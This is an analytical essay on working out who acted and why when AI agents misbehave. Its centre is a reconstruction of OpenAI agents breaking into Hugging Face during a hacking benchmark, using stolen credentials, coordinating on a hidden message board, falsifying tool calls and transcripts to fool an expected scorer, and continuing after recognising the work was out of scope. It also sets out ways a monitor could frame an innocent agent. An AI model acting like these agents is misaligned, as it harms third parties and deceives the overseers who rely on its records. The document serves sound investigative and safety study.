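Summerfield and colleagues compare research on scheming, in which AI systems covertly pursue goals that people don't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Researchers were excited when Washoe, a chimpanzee, saw a swan and signed "water bird". The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, and found that the trainers unconsciously prompted the signs they hoped to see. Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive plea for an orange.

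They find similar weaknesses in the research on AI. In the widely repeated story of GPT-4 pretending to be blind and hiring a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test for telling humans from computers, a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model. A study of models cheating at chess defined hacks to include unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. In another study, a model gave more wrong answers when instructed to, which is explained by the model simply following the instruction.

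The most useful challenge from Summerfield and colleagues concerns conflicting instructions. If researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut down, it has to break one of the instructions. Summerfield's group suggests an equivalent experiment in which a model must recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. Nobody would call its wavering between the two a threat to humanity. The group also questions language such as "pretending", because a model can play many roles and may have no settled identity behind them. Playing a harmful role therefore does not show that the model wants to cause harm.

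These criticisms do not apply to all of the research. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 hacked at chess, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games. They also acknowledge that more studies now include control conditions and that some researchers register their analysis plans in advance. The paper on the trading experiment had described its result as proof that such behaviour can occur, and made no claim about how often it does. AISI, where Summerfield and colleagues work, counted the unsanctioned actions across all of its July 2026 runs.

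The objection about role-play is weaker when the agent is connected to real systems. If A uploads real customer records while playing a thief, the customers have still lost their data. Ward and colleagues' behavioural definition doesn't require deciding whether a model has inner beliefs or a settled identity, because it depends only on how the model's actions change when an outcome is fixed. Role-play still matters for predicting what A will do next, since an agent that stole only because its prompt set up a heist may be harmless elsewhere.

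An accusation, unlike a scientific claim about AI systems in general, can reasonably start from an anecdote, because one leak can justify an investigation even if it never happens again. But the investigator still needs the comparisons that Summerfield and colleagues ask for. If the monitor quotes a line in which A calls the customer table "valuable", the investigator can't tell whether the quotation counts against A without knowing how often innocent agents write the same thing.

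### Whether the agent thought it was an exercise

Developers test agents on hacking challenges, and an agent may attack a real system because it believes the system is part of the test. OpenAI first said that its agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity benchmark. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* (2026) reports that, according to METR, Anthropic has reported similar incidents in which agents escaped closed test environments to cheat on their tasks.

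One can argue that agents in such cases did what their developers asked, since they used hacking to solve a hacking problem. Under the formal definitions, an agent that believed a company's server was a practice target did not intend to break into a real company, just as Louis did not intend to run over his uncle. On this view, the fault lies mainly with whoever set up the test and left a way out of it.

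The opposing argument is that a request to solve a challenge does not include permission to leave the test environment, and that getting out of a closed environment is a sign that something lies outside it. An agent may also have doubted that its target was part of the test and carried on anyway. If it wrote in its reasoning that a server looked real and then attacked that server, a mistaken belief that the server was simulated no longer explains the attack.

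To decide between these views, an investigator needs evidence of what the agent believed at each step, such as whether it saw the name of a real company, whether it checked who owned the server, and what it did when real people replied. General tests of the model are less useful. Researchers have found that models can often tell transcripts of tests from ordinary conversations when asked, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that this does not show that a model knows it is being tested while it acts.

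The investigator can also rerun the case and tell the agent clearly that the server is real and off limits. If the agent stops, it may have misunderstood the first time. If it continues, misunderstanding is a much less likely explanation. Neither result is conclusive, because the rerun happens in a copy, and an agent that recognises the copy may reasonably ignore the warning.

### METR's proposal for investigating motives

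After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, proposed that AI companies log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth. The Decoder reports that, under the proposal, independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at major developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some agents had tried to hide what they had done.

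The investigators would first establish what happened, including which models took part, which safeguards were active and how the agents' reasoning changed during the incident. They would also ask whether the agents deceived people, whether several copies worked together, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look in training for the cause of the motive, such as runs that had rewarded similar behaviour, and check whether the developer's planned fix would remove it.

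METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, it suggests retraining a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower early investigations that would make the basic facts public sooner.

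The customer whose data leaked could do almost none of this alone. The company can rerun A in a restored copy of its own systems, but only the developer can examine what A's training rewarded. The training matters because a motive learned there could appear in every copy of the model. If A uploaded customer data because earlier versions had earned rewards for passing tests by any available means, copies of it would probably do something similar at other companies.

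### Was A seeking the data or fixing the test?

The investigators first check A's transcript to see whether A worked on the billing test before it requested the customer table, whether it took the few records the test needed or all 40,000, and whether it went back to the test after the upload. Then they repeatedly restore the system to its state before step 212, change one thing, and let A choose again. The four explanations predict different results for these reruns.

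| Change | A wanted the records | A was fixing the test and didn't care that the records were real | A was fixing the test and thought the records were invented | A was obeying a planted comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The test already passes | uploads | stops | stops | uploads |
| The file is clearly labelled as invented data | stops | uploads | uploads | uploads |
| The file is clearly labelled as real customer data | uploads | uploads | stops | uploads |
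| The comment is gone | uploads | uploads | uploads | stops |

Suppose A uploads the file in 41 of 50 unchanged reruns. It does so in only 3 of 50 when the test already passes, but in 40 when the file contains invented data, 38 when the label identifies the records as real, and 42 without the comment. These results fit an agent that was trying to fix the test and was not deterred by the records being real. They also count against a mixture of motives, because an agent that wanted the records enough to take them for their own sake would have kept uploading them when the test already passed.

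The 38 uploads suggest that knowing the records were real would not have stopped A, but they don't prove that A knew this on the night. To prove that it did, the investigators need a step in the transcript where A read something that identified the records as real.

Whether A intended the leak depends partly on how the investigators describe it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a loop of track, where hitting one man will stop it. In their model, the person who pulls the lever intended the collision but not the man's death if the two are separate events, and intended both if they are a single event. Similarly, A intended the file to reach the outside server, because the error checker ran there, but it gained nothing from strangers having the records. An accuser who uses one variable, "data outside the company", for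 both events will find that A intended the leak.

The investigators should therefore record the narrower finding that A deliberately sent the file out to fix a test. They also need to check that A behaved typically that night, since reruns show only what it tends to do. If the original transcript shows A opening the error checker's report at step 216 and correcting the billing test at step 217, it supports the same explanation. If A never returned to the test, the explanation drawn from the reruns may be wrong for that night, even if it fits A's usual behaviour.

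## The attack on Hugging Face: establishing who acted and why

Investigators can't rerun an agent without the model it ran on. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI locked away the model behind most of the attack, so outside investigators had to use records to work out who had acted and why. They had far more records than most victims will get, including the agents' reasoning, but some of their conclusions are still uncertain.

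### How the attack happened

The attack grew out of ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether an agent can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Each task gives the agent a target program and one vulnerability to use. To prove that it got in, the agent retrieves a flag, a piece of data stored on the target. OpenAI ran the benchmark on tens of thousands of agents with some of its usual safeguards switched off to measure its models' full hacking ability. About 95% of the agents that joined the attack used an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

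Many of the tasks were impossible by accident, because the vulnerability gave no way to reach the flag. METR cites the benchmark creators' estimate that this is true of 30% to 40% of the target programs. In OpenAI's own tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July, one agent began leaving messages there as folder names, and others soon replied. About 1,200 agents had used this message board by 13 July. Ninety-three percent of the tasks they discussed on it were among the 198 that no model had solved.

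On 10 July, an agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent got a Hugging Face server to disclose files, and in the afternoon another agent ran its own commands there. According to OpenAI, the agents eventually ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. Many of the agents stopped abruptly at about 01:30 on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

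### Linking the attack to OpenAI

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI system had carried out the intrusion, but the company did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. Staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with the intrusion, which is how OpenAI found out that it was responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

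The matching credentials were not conclusive, because agents had collected some credentials from public pages where anyone could have copied them. OpenAI writes only that, given the match, the two companies might have been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found two more specific matches, the network name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account.

*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions. The company reconstructed them from logs on an outside machine that the agents had used, and compared them with its own servers' logs. Hugging Face calls the attacker "the agent" in the timeline, whereas METR counted roughly 700 agents. The agents shared credentials and sent commands through the same outside machine, so Hugging Face would have found it hard to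 tell them apart.

### Tracing messages to agents

Investigators could use OpenAI's transcripts to tell the agents apart, but only if they had the right transcripts. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, visited OpenAI three times in July and August. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion.

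To find out how much activity was missing from the transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and concluded that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

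OpenAI then supplied about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It chose these with a simpler rule, taking every ExploitGym run by the two models from 7 to 13 July whose transcript mentioned the board's location. The investigators now had about 1,300 transcripts in total, and they drew a new sample of 100 messages. An AI analyst traced 93 of the messages to the exact action that wrote each one, and another six only to the agent responsible.

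METR concluded that the agents in its transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The sample only just supports this, because one miss in 100 is compatible with a true share of about 95%. The sample also covers messages rather than agents, so it could not detect an agent that took credentials from the board and used them without ever writing a message. However, OpenAI's search rule should have caught such an agent, because reading the board would usually leave the board's location in the agent's transcript.

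Some of the hard-to-trace messages show why an agent's own account is not enough. Two came from the same agent, whose software container had reset and wiped part of its transcript and its memory. The agent later came across these messages and noted in its reasoning that it did not remember sending them. If an investigator had asked whether it wrote them, it could have given a false answer without lying. A script that an agent had left running sent another message hours after the last entry in that agent's transcript.

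The investigators also had trouble interpreting names. PHASEONE appeared throughout the messages, and they at first took it for a stage in one of the agents' projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was the name of an agent that had issued about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. They weren't confident that a name usually belonged to one agent until they had traced messages to transcripts.

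The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, which made it hard to establish who did something first. The investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent checked a clock. In about 139,000 tests against known times, half of the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. These tests mostly covered stretches with many clock readings, so estimates elsewhere are less reliable. One agent appeared to have falsified a tool call before the board existed. METR thinks that the order or timing was probably wrong, or that the agent had not falsified anything.

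### From the group to a single agent

When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours. Over 90% of them joined in. An accusation against one of these agents, chosen at random, would therefore have an over 90% chance of being right, but accusing all 533 on the same grounds could mean up to 53 false accusations.

At least one agent decided against taking part. It noticed that another agent probably controlled a Hugging Face account and had uploaded malicious datasets, and it judged this to be malicious activity it should avoid. OpenAI had assembled the first set of transcripts partly by searching for mentions of Hugging Face's web address and the vulnerabilities used. That search could easily pick up transcripts of agents that discussed the attack while refusing to join it.

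Agents could also take part in very different ways. METR's figure of roughly 700 attackers comes from an AI classifier that also counted activities that clearly served the attack, such as searching the internet for Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI describes several individual GPT-5.6 agents more precisely. One ran code on a Hugging Face machine, tried to get wider access and was refused. Another used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Both belong on a list of attackers, although the second did not run code on Hugging Face's systems.

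Even agents deeply involved in the attack set different limits on what they would do. One agent found email credentials on the outside machine and asked the board whether it should write to a researcher for access to a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get access). The agent that had asked identified the vetoing agent in its reasoning as 38148c, which had found the Hugging Face credentials and first made the server disclose files. It would be false to claim that 38148c would do anything to get the data, even though it did more than most to make the attack possible.

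### Which agent caused the breach?

The records show a fairly clear chain of events. The agent that started the board spotted a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked for credentials. A second agent, 38148c, found them and later discovered how to extract files. A third reproduced the method and posted it, and a fourth, JAN183411, was the first to run commands on Hugging Face's machines.

It is less clear that the breach would have failed without any particular agent. Agents on the board often had the same idea independently. Two invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, and at least three seem to have falsified a tool call before the agent whose method became popular. With hundreds of agents searching, another might well have found the credentials. Nobody could test this, because METR had no access to the research model and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either.

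People also had chances to prevent the attack. On 27 June, after a security alert, OpenAI's responders connected suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised against stopping the run, saying it was unnecessary. After an outage, OpenAI replaced the server, and it restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such warnings. A complete account of the causes would include these decisions as well as the agents' actions.

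### Recovered files and completed actions

The message board also held files, many of them programs. The investigators identified 5,855 files and decoded 4,489 of them, but ran or inspected far fewer. A recovered program shows what an agent had available, but not that the program ran or worked.

OpenAI's report distinguishes attempts from results in several places. One agent confirmed that a flaw would let it run commands on Hugging Face's machines but did not run any, and another agent used the flaw soon afterwards. In a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems, an agent replaced a trusted software image in the package server's store with one it controlled. OpenAI confirmed the replacement but found no evidence that any other system had loaded the replacement image. Someone with only the agent's files could have concluded that this attack fully succeeded.

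### The scorer the agents imagined

The agents could work out the right answers to their tasks days before they attacked Hugging Face. Within hours of the board's creation on 8 July, they had found a way to calculate the flag for any task without breaking into the target. One agent checked the method against a real flag, and it matched. The agents could not have calculated a random string like the one in the checker described earlier.

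The agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an AI scorer would also read their transcripts, so they did not simply submit the flags. An agent could get the same flag by exploiting the target or by calculating it, and the agents expected the scorer to check whether they had used the intended vulnerability. They called such a scorer "causal". Its check would distinguish a possible cause of the result from the actual one.

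Agents that had already seen their calculated flag described themselves as "poisoned", because they expected the scorer to find where the flag first appeared in the transcript. PHASEONE and hundreds of other agents tried to get around this by swapping the target for an easier one, altering their transcripts or interfering with the scoring. Much of this amounted to fabricating evidence that the intended vulnerability had actually produced the flag.

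METR understands that OpenAI never built a scorer with this check, and that the agents could have got full marks by submitting the calculated flags. Investigators therefore have to start from what the agents believed in order to explain the attack.

### Answers, or information about the scorer?

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the models were searching Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass ExploitGym. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, also describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR, which published its findings the same day without having seen OpenAI's report, concluded instead that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked.

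The order of events supports METR's point that agents who wanted only the flags would have had no reason to break into Hugging Face. By the morning of 9 July, agents on the board were telling newcomers that they could calculate the flags, and the attack began nearly two days later. This resembles the behavioural test of intent, with the flags as the guaranteed outcome.

But "answers" can also mean worked solutions. An agent that feared a causal scorer could have benefited from a record of someone else exploiting the same target through the intended vulnerability. Already having the flag does not rule out this motive. METR replies that many agents were very confident that their tasks were impossible, in which case there was no legitimate solution to steal.

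The investigators also had an AI analyst examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, in the hour when the most agents joined. An agent could have several reasons for taking part.

| Reason the AI analyst detected | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
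| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The top two reasons are nearly tied, so METR's conclusion depends more on the main motive that the analyst tried to assign to each agent. The analyst chose the scorer for around 60% of agents and solutions or other agents' attempts for roughly 30%. METR did not have time to check these labels closely and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. For example, an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts because they could reveal how the scorer had judged those attempts.

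JAN183411's reasoning is difficult to classify because a reader could fairly assign it to several rows of the table. Before the agent became one of the main coordinators, it hoped to find hidden logs of earlier agents attempting its exact task. It added that even failed attempts might contain new ideas, and that it had plenty of budget left to help other agents.

Later events are not decisive either. PHASEONE hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the ExploitGym targets, and it seemed to lose interest when other agents found no connection. Activity on the board also fell after the attack produced little information about the scorer. But by then the sudden shutdown on 12 July had removed all the main coordinators, and PHASEONE's transcript ends shortly after it seemed to lose interest.

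There is strong evidence that the agents wanted more than the flags, but weaker evidence on whether they wanted information about the scorer more than worked solutions. Rerunning the task and truthfully telling the agents that only the flag counted could help answer this. If they then submitted the calculated flag and left Hugging Face alone, their belief that something besides the flag would be checked had driven the attack. This matters for prevention because hiding solutions more carefully would do little to stop agents looking for the scorer's code.

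### Whether the agents knew it was out of bounds

The transcripts are evidence against the suggestion in Fortune's July article that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The task instructions limited agents to the specified vulnerability, and one agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part.

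METR found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task. That finding comes from only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it does not show what each of the 700 agents believed. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, but none of those agents did. Some thought it wasn't their task, and others saw no easy way to make a report.

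In the agents' defence, they received requests and assignments on the board and may have treated them as instructions. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes this training carried over to improvised channels. That might explain why an agent accepted an assignment, but not why agents that recognised the attack as out of scope carried on.

METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, but OpenAI investigated that itself. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw to get the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of these runs, agents also probed systems outside their tasks increasingly often.

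These findings make it plausible that training taught the model to look for ways around a blocked task, but the behaviour could also have increased for other reasons as the model became more capable. OpenAI also reports that, in preliminary tests, agents compromised outside systems over 100 times less often when run with the instructions and software it uses in its products. This suggests that the set-up had a large effect, but it doesn't show which motive led to the attack in July.

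### Falsified transcripts and borrowed names

The investigators found falsified tool calls in at least 96 transcripts. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". They found only small tests like this, and expected that if an agent had hidden its actions on a large scale, they would also have seen medium-sized cases.

That argument is reasonable but not conclusive. The classifier missed some falsified calls, including those of the agent that had started the board, and a good enough forgery might leave no evidence. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents said they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators, but a human who relied on the same transcript would be fooled too.

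The two reports appear to conflict here. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of tool calls affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately use. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, and guesses that a scoring model would have used transcripts like these. Both could be right if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a separate log. Comparing one of the 96 transcripts with that log could settle the question.

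Any agent could post on the message board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an unwanted response. Soon afterwards, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures to their messages, which let a reader check that two messages came from the holder of the same secret key. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published keys and sent 429 signed messages.

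The signatures do little to show who attacked Hugging Face. The agents sent over 63,000 ordinary messages between 6 and 13 July, and the attack peaked two days before the first signature. A signature also links a message only to whoever first claimed the name. At least one agent ran a script because it was signed, apparently without checking the signature. Tracing a message to the action that wrote it gives better evidence because it does not depend on the name.

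The investigators could not completely rule out changes to the board, because agents had gained administrator access to the package server by the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. The investigators did see agents try to edit or delete messages, but those attempts failed.

### The terms of the investigation

The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and interviewed nine of its researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

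OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover and agreed seven questions with the investigators. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the dates as 7 to 13 July. METR gives them as 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. The agreement left out the earlier message boards in training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, whether the agents had used the board to hack anyone else, and how well OpenAI had responded. The investigation therefore can't show whether the attack on Hugging Face was typical of these agents.

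OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. The investigators' private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in METR's report, so the investigators paraphrased others. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. Outside readers cannot verify this or check the paraphrases against the original wording.

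METR also acknowledges that it relies on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting outside investigators in future. It writes that this pressure, which no contract would show, affected its judgement calls while drafting the report, but that it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI let the investigators return twice and supplied the data that exposed the gaps in their first drafts. But an investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to the records.

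### GPT-5.6 Sol as an analyst

The AI agents that did most of the investigators' reading ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered some of the attackers. METR did not notice the model lying, but was not confident that it would have detected a lie. METR was particularly wary because reading the transcripts might have encouraged the model to side with the agents in them.

The errors it did find were more ordinary. One analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The first search for deception missed the falsified tool calls. METR believes a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' mistakes.

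GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it routine diagnostics. The analyst's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. Its reasons were that other agents on the board had approved the change, and that the agent might have believed the repository's owner had too.

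This bias affects judgements about motive and deception much more than the tracing of messages, because a human can check a traced message by comparing its text with the action that produced it. METR reports that agents only rarely reasoned about evading detection by humans, but that finding relies on searches by GPT-5.6 Sol. If the model excused deception elsewhere as it did with the malicious change, the true number of cases is higher.

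## How a monitor could frame an innocent agent

GPT-5.6 Sol's errors in the Hugging Face investigation appear to have been unintentional. But a monitor could make similar errors on purpose to get an agent blamed, by leaving out data or describing a harmless action as an attack. Framing means making an innocent agent look guilty with false, planted or selectively presented evidence. Asking for a working demonstration does little to prevent framing.

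### Honest error

Monitors also accuse innocent agents by mistake, so a false accusation alone doesn't prove framing. In *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked two language models to reconstruct what AI agents had done in 64 simulated banking tasks. The agents had cited their sources with labels such as "in-3", and a separate table showed which source each label stood for. In 28 cases, identifying the cited source required that table. When the researchers withheld it, one model, a version of Claude Sonnet, still named a source in 26 of those cases, and 22 of those answers matched the full record.

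A monitor that guesses this well will seem reliable, and an engineer who checks only its conclusions won't notice that it had no evidence for them. When it guesses wrong, the monitor could still blame an agent for using a document the agent never cited.

Other agents' mistakes can mislead a monitor too. *Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) simulated a supply chain of six agents that each filed a report, which an AI auditor read to find where a fault had entered. In 7,996 cases with no fault and no complaint from any agent, the auditor accused nobody. When an agent raised a false alarm, the auditor often repeated it, naming an innocent party in 34.4% of these cases when the agents ran on GPT-4.1 Mini and in 62.6% when they ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. So an agent may be able to frame another by filing a false report that an honest monitor believes.

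The wording of the auditor's instructions also mattered. In an earlier run, the prompt wrongly stated that someone had introduced a defect, and the auditor agreed in 62.3% and 83.3% of the faultless, silent cases. Arslan treats this as obedience to the prompt and does not use it to draw conclusions about fabrication. But a company that tells its monitor to find out which agent stole the data is similarly assuming that an agent stole it.

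Even with a neutral prompt, a monitor may blame an innocent agent once something has gone wrong. In *Audita*, Du and Chen (2026) gave language models simulated robot accidents that were nobody's fault. The models named a culprit in every run, although the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Du and Chen mainly used Qwen2.5-72B, an old model, so newer ones may do better. Still, a monitor investigating a leak is in a similar position, because it starts with a real harm and a list of suspects.

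One way to separate error from framing is to give the monitor better evidence and see whether it changes its conclusion. Both of Yun and colleagues' models improved when they received the missing table. Persisting with an accusation is only weak evidence of framing, since an honest monitor may also persist. An action that only a false accusation would require, such as creating a record or deleting a line, is more suspicious.

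### Quoting selectively

Suppose A wrote at step 208 that the quickest fix was to upload the whole customer table, then decided against it at step 209 because the records were real. A monitor can quote step 208 and leave out step 209. It only needs to be able to read A's transcript and choose what the investigator sees. The quotation passes a word-for-word check. The monitor's script also still works, because it relies on the open debug address, not on anything A wrote.

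An engineer who reads one step further will find the omission. If the engineer has only the monitor's extract, the warning sign is that neither A's later commands nor the server log contains the planned upload.

Omitting a suspect is harder to detect than omitting lines from a transcript. The monitor could report that A contacted the debug address without mentioning that B did too, and A's transcript would not reveal the omission. In another of Du and Chen's simulations, a robot struck a worker because the party responsible for ordering a halt stayed silent. When the researchers left that party out of the list of suspects, language models blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs.

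### Mistaking the monitor's test for A's act

A monitor has to test its script before submitting it. Suppose it does so at 02:14 on the live service instead of a copy, using the account that A and B share. The server answers the script's eight requests by sending out 40,000 customer records, so the test itself causes the data leak. A's transcript has a gap at that time, so the monitor attributes the eight requests to A and attaches the script as its demonstration.

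To frame A, the monitor needs the shared login and a connection to the live service, which many companies would give it for routine testing. A monitor that lost its memory of the test could even report A in good faith, much as the Hugging Face attacker did not recognise its own messages.

When an engineer runs the script on a copy, it produces exactly the traces in the server log, because the same script produced the original traces. The match may be closer than it would be after a real theft. An agent that came across the debug address during other work would probably have made some exploratory requests, whereas a finished script goes straight to the customer table.

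Timestamps are likely to expose the monitor. The monitor supposedly wrote the script to explain a leak at 02:14, so the file should not have existed before then. The requests should also have come from the machine A was using, and the monitor's transcript should not show the script being run at that time. The company can check all this only if it keeps records of both the monitor and A.

### Creating the opportunity or prompting the act

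A monitor that can change settings could open the debug address itself and wait for an agent to use it. A monitor that can write to the files A reads could leave a comment suggesting that A upload the customer table to an outside error checker. In both cases the flaw is real, so the script works, and A's transcript is complete and accurate.

A may describe an idea as its own when it came from someone else. *XYEval* (2026), a test of how agents respond to bad advice, found that agents sometimes presented a user's misleading suggestion as their own hypothesis. Such first-person claims more than doubled, for both models examined, when the prompt contained a misleading suggestion. If A writes "I think the file should go to the outside checker", the investigator should check whether the same idea appears in what A read earlier. The settings record should show who opened the address, and the file's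 history should show who wrote the comment. Rerunning the case without it, as in the tests of A's aims, helps show whether the comment prompted the act.

An innocent agent can also become an actual cause of the harm without breaking any rule. Du and Chen simulated an attacker that sent a harmful command only when a particular message from the victim was present, and otherwise behaved normally. They also tested an attack that left only the victim able to prevent a harm. The victim became an actual cause of the outcome in all 600 incidents. In the company's case, the monitor could arrange for data to leave only on nights when A requests the billing page. In a counterfactual rerun without A's request, the leak would not happen, so the probability of necessity would be close to 1.

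Du and Chen's system identified the attacker in all 600 incidents. It never found the victim at fault, because it required evidence that the accused had broken one of its own registered duties. This protection depends on someone having written suitable duties in advance, and it would help less if the monitor persuaded A to break one. A would then have committed a real violation, and investigators would have to weigh that against the monitor's part in causing it.

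### Altering or inventing records

A monitor that can write to the transcript store can add a request that A never made. It can copy the request from its own script, so the demonstration runs and matches the transcript exactly. In Du and Chen's simulations, forged entries in unsigned records made an innocent party look responsible in all 450 trials. The same forgeries failed when each entry carried its author's cryptographic signature.

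If A really sent the request to the debug address, the server's log should have a matching line, and the records it fetched should appear in A's later steps. To make a forged request consistent with this evidence, the monitor has to forge records on several machines. Agents can falsify transcripts too, as OpenAI's did, so a false entry doesn't by itself show that the monitor forged it.

A criminal case in India involved a similar question about planted evidence. After violence at Bhima Koregaon, Maharashtra, in January 2018, police arrested the activist Rona Wilson and 15 others and accused them of conspiring against the state. The key evidence included letters from Wilson's laptop. In July 2020, his lawyers asked Arsenal Consulting, a digital forensics firm in the United States, to examine the electronic evidence. Arsenal concluded that a hacker had gained access to the laptop at least 22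 months before the police raid and planted at least ten letters. A second report described how the hacker had planted another 22 files.

The hacker had used NetWire, a program for controlling someone else's computer. The Wire's *Incriminating Letters Were ‘Planted’ on Rona Wilson’s Laptop* reports that Arsenal built tools to find and decrypt NetWire's logs, and recovered full or partial logs from 57 days. Arsenal also traced which programs had started which. For one document, Scroll.in reports that NetWire started at 5.04 pm on 11 January 2018, and the attacker then unpacked three files between 5.10 and 5.12 pm. According to Jalihal, a journalist at the Reporters' Collective, Arsenal found that nobody who directly handled the computer had created, opened or used the 22 files.

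India's National Investigation Agency, which had taken over the case, disputed these findings in a 2021 affidavit to the Bombay High Court. ThePrint's *Bhima Koregaon suspect's laptop was hacked to plant evidence, US firm claims* reports that the agency called them a "distortion of facts". According to Frontline, the agency also said that a forensic laboratory in Pune found no evidence of malware on the seized devices.

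Arsenal worked for the defence, so its conclusions need independent checking. But its account gives exact times and names the programs involved, so another expert could test these details against a copy of the disk. A bare statement that a laboratory found no malware is harder to assess, because a search can miss a program it was not designed to find.

The corresponding sign in A's case would be a written plan to steal the data, saved in a file that A's transcript doesn't show it creating or opening. Exposing a forgery also depends heavily on what the forger leaves behind, such as the recovered NetWire logs. A monitor that controlled all the company's records might leave no such logs.

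### Pinning another agent's act on A

If B took the data, the monitor can submit B's actual method as its demonstration. The script works, the harm is real and the server's traces are genuine, so the monitor has to falsify only the link to A. It needs to know what B did and be able to relabel a record or imitate something distinctive about A's work.

The attackers behind Olympic Destroyer did something similar in 2018, when their malware disrupted IT systems before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. The malware's file-erasing code resembled code used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky found a much closer match in the Rich header, a section of a program file that identifies the tools used to build it. According to Kaspersky, as quoted by Security Affairs, the header was a 100% match with known Lazarus files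 and had "zero overlap" with any other file known to Kaspersky.

Kaspersky had access to an affected server at a hotel in Pyeongchang, and its researchers thought the match did not fit the rest of the evidence. Dark Reading's *Olympic Destroyer's 'False Flag' Changes the Game* reports that one of them, Igor Soumenkov, discovered that someone had forged the header. According to Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018), the forged header made the malware look as if its authors had used out-of-date software. The attackers had also protected the malware with the password "123", whereas the earlier North Korean attacks had used passwords of more than 30 characters.

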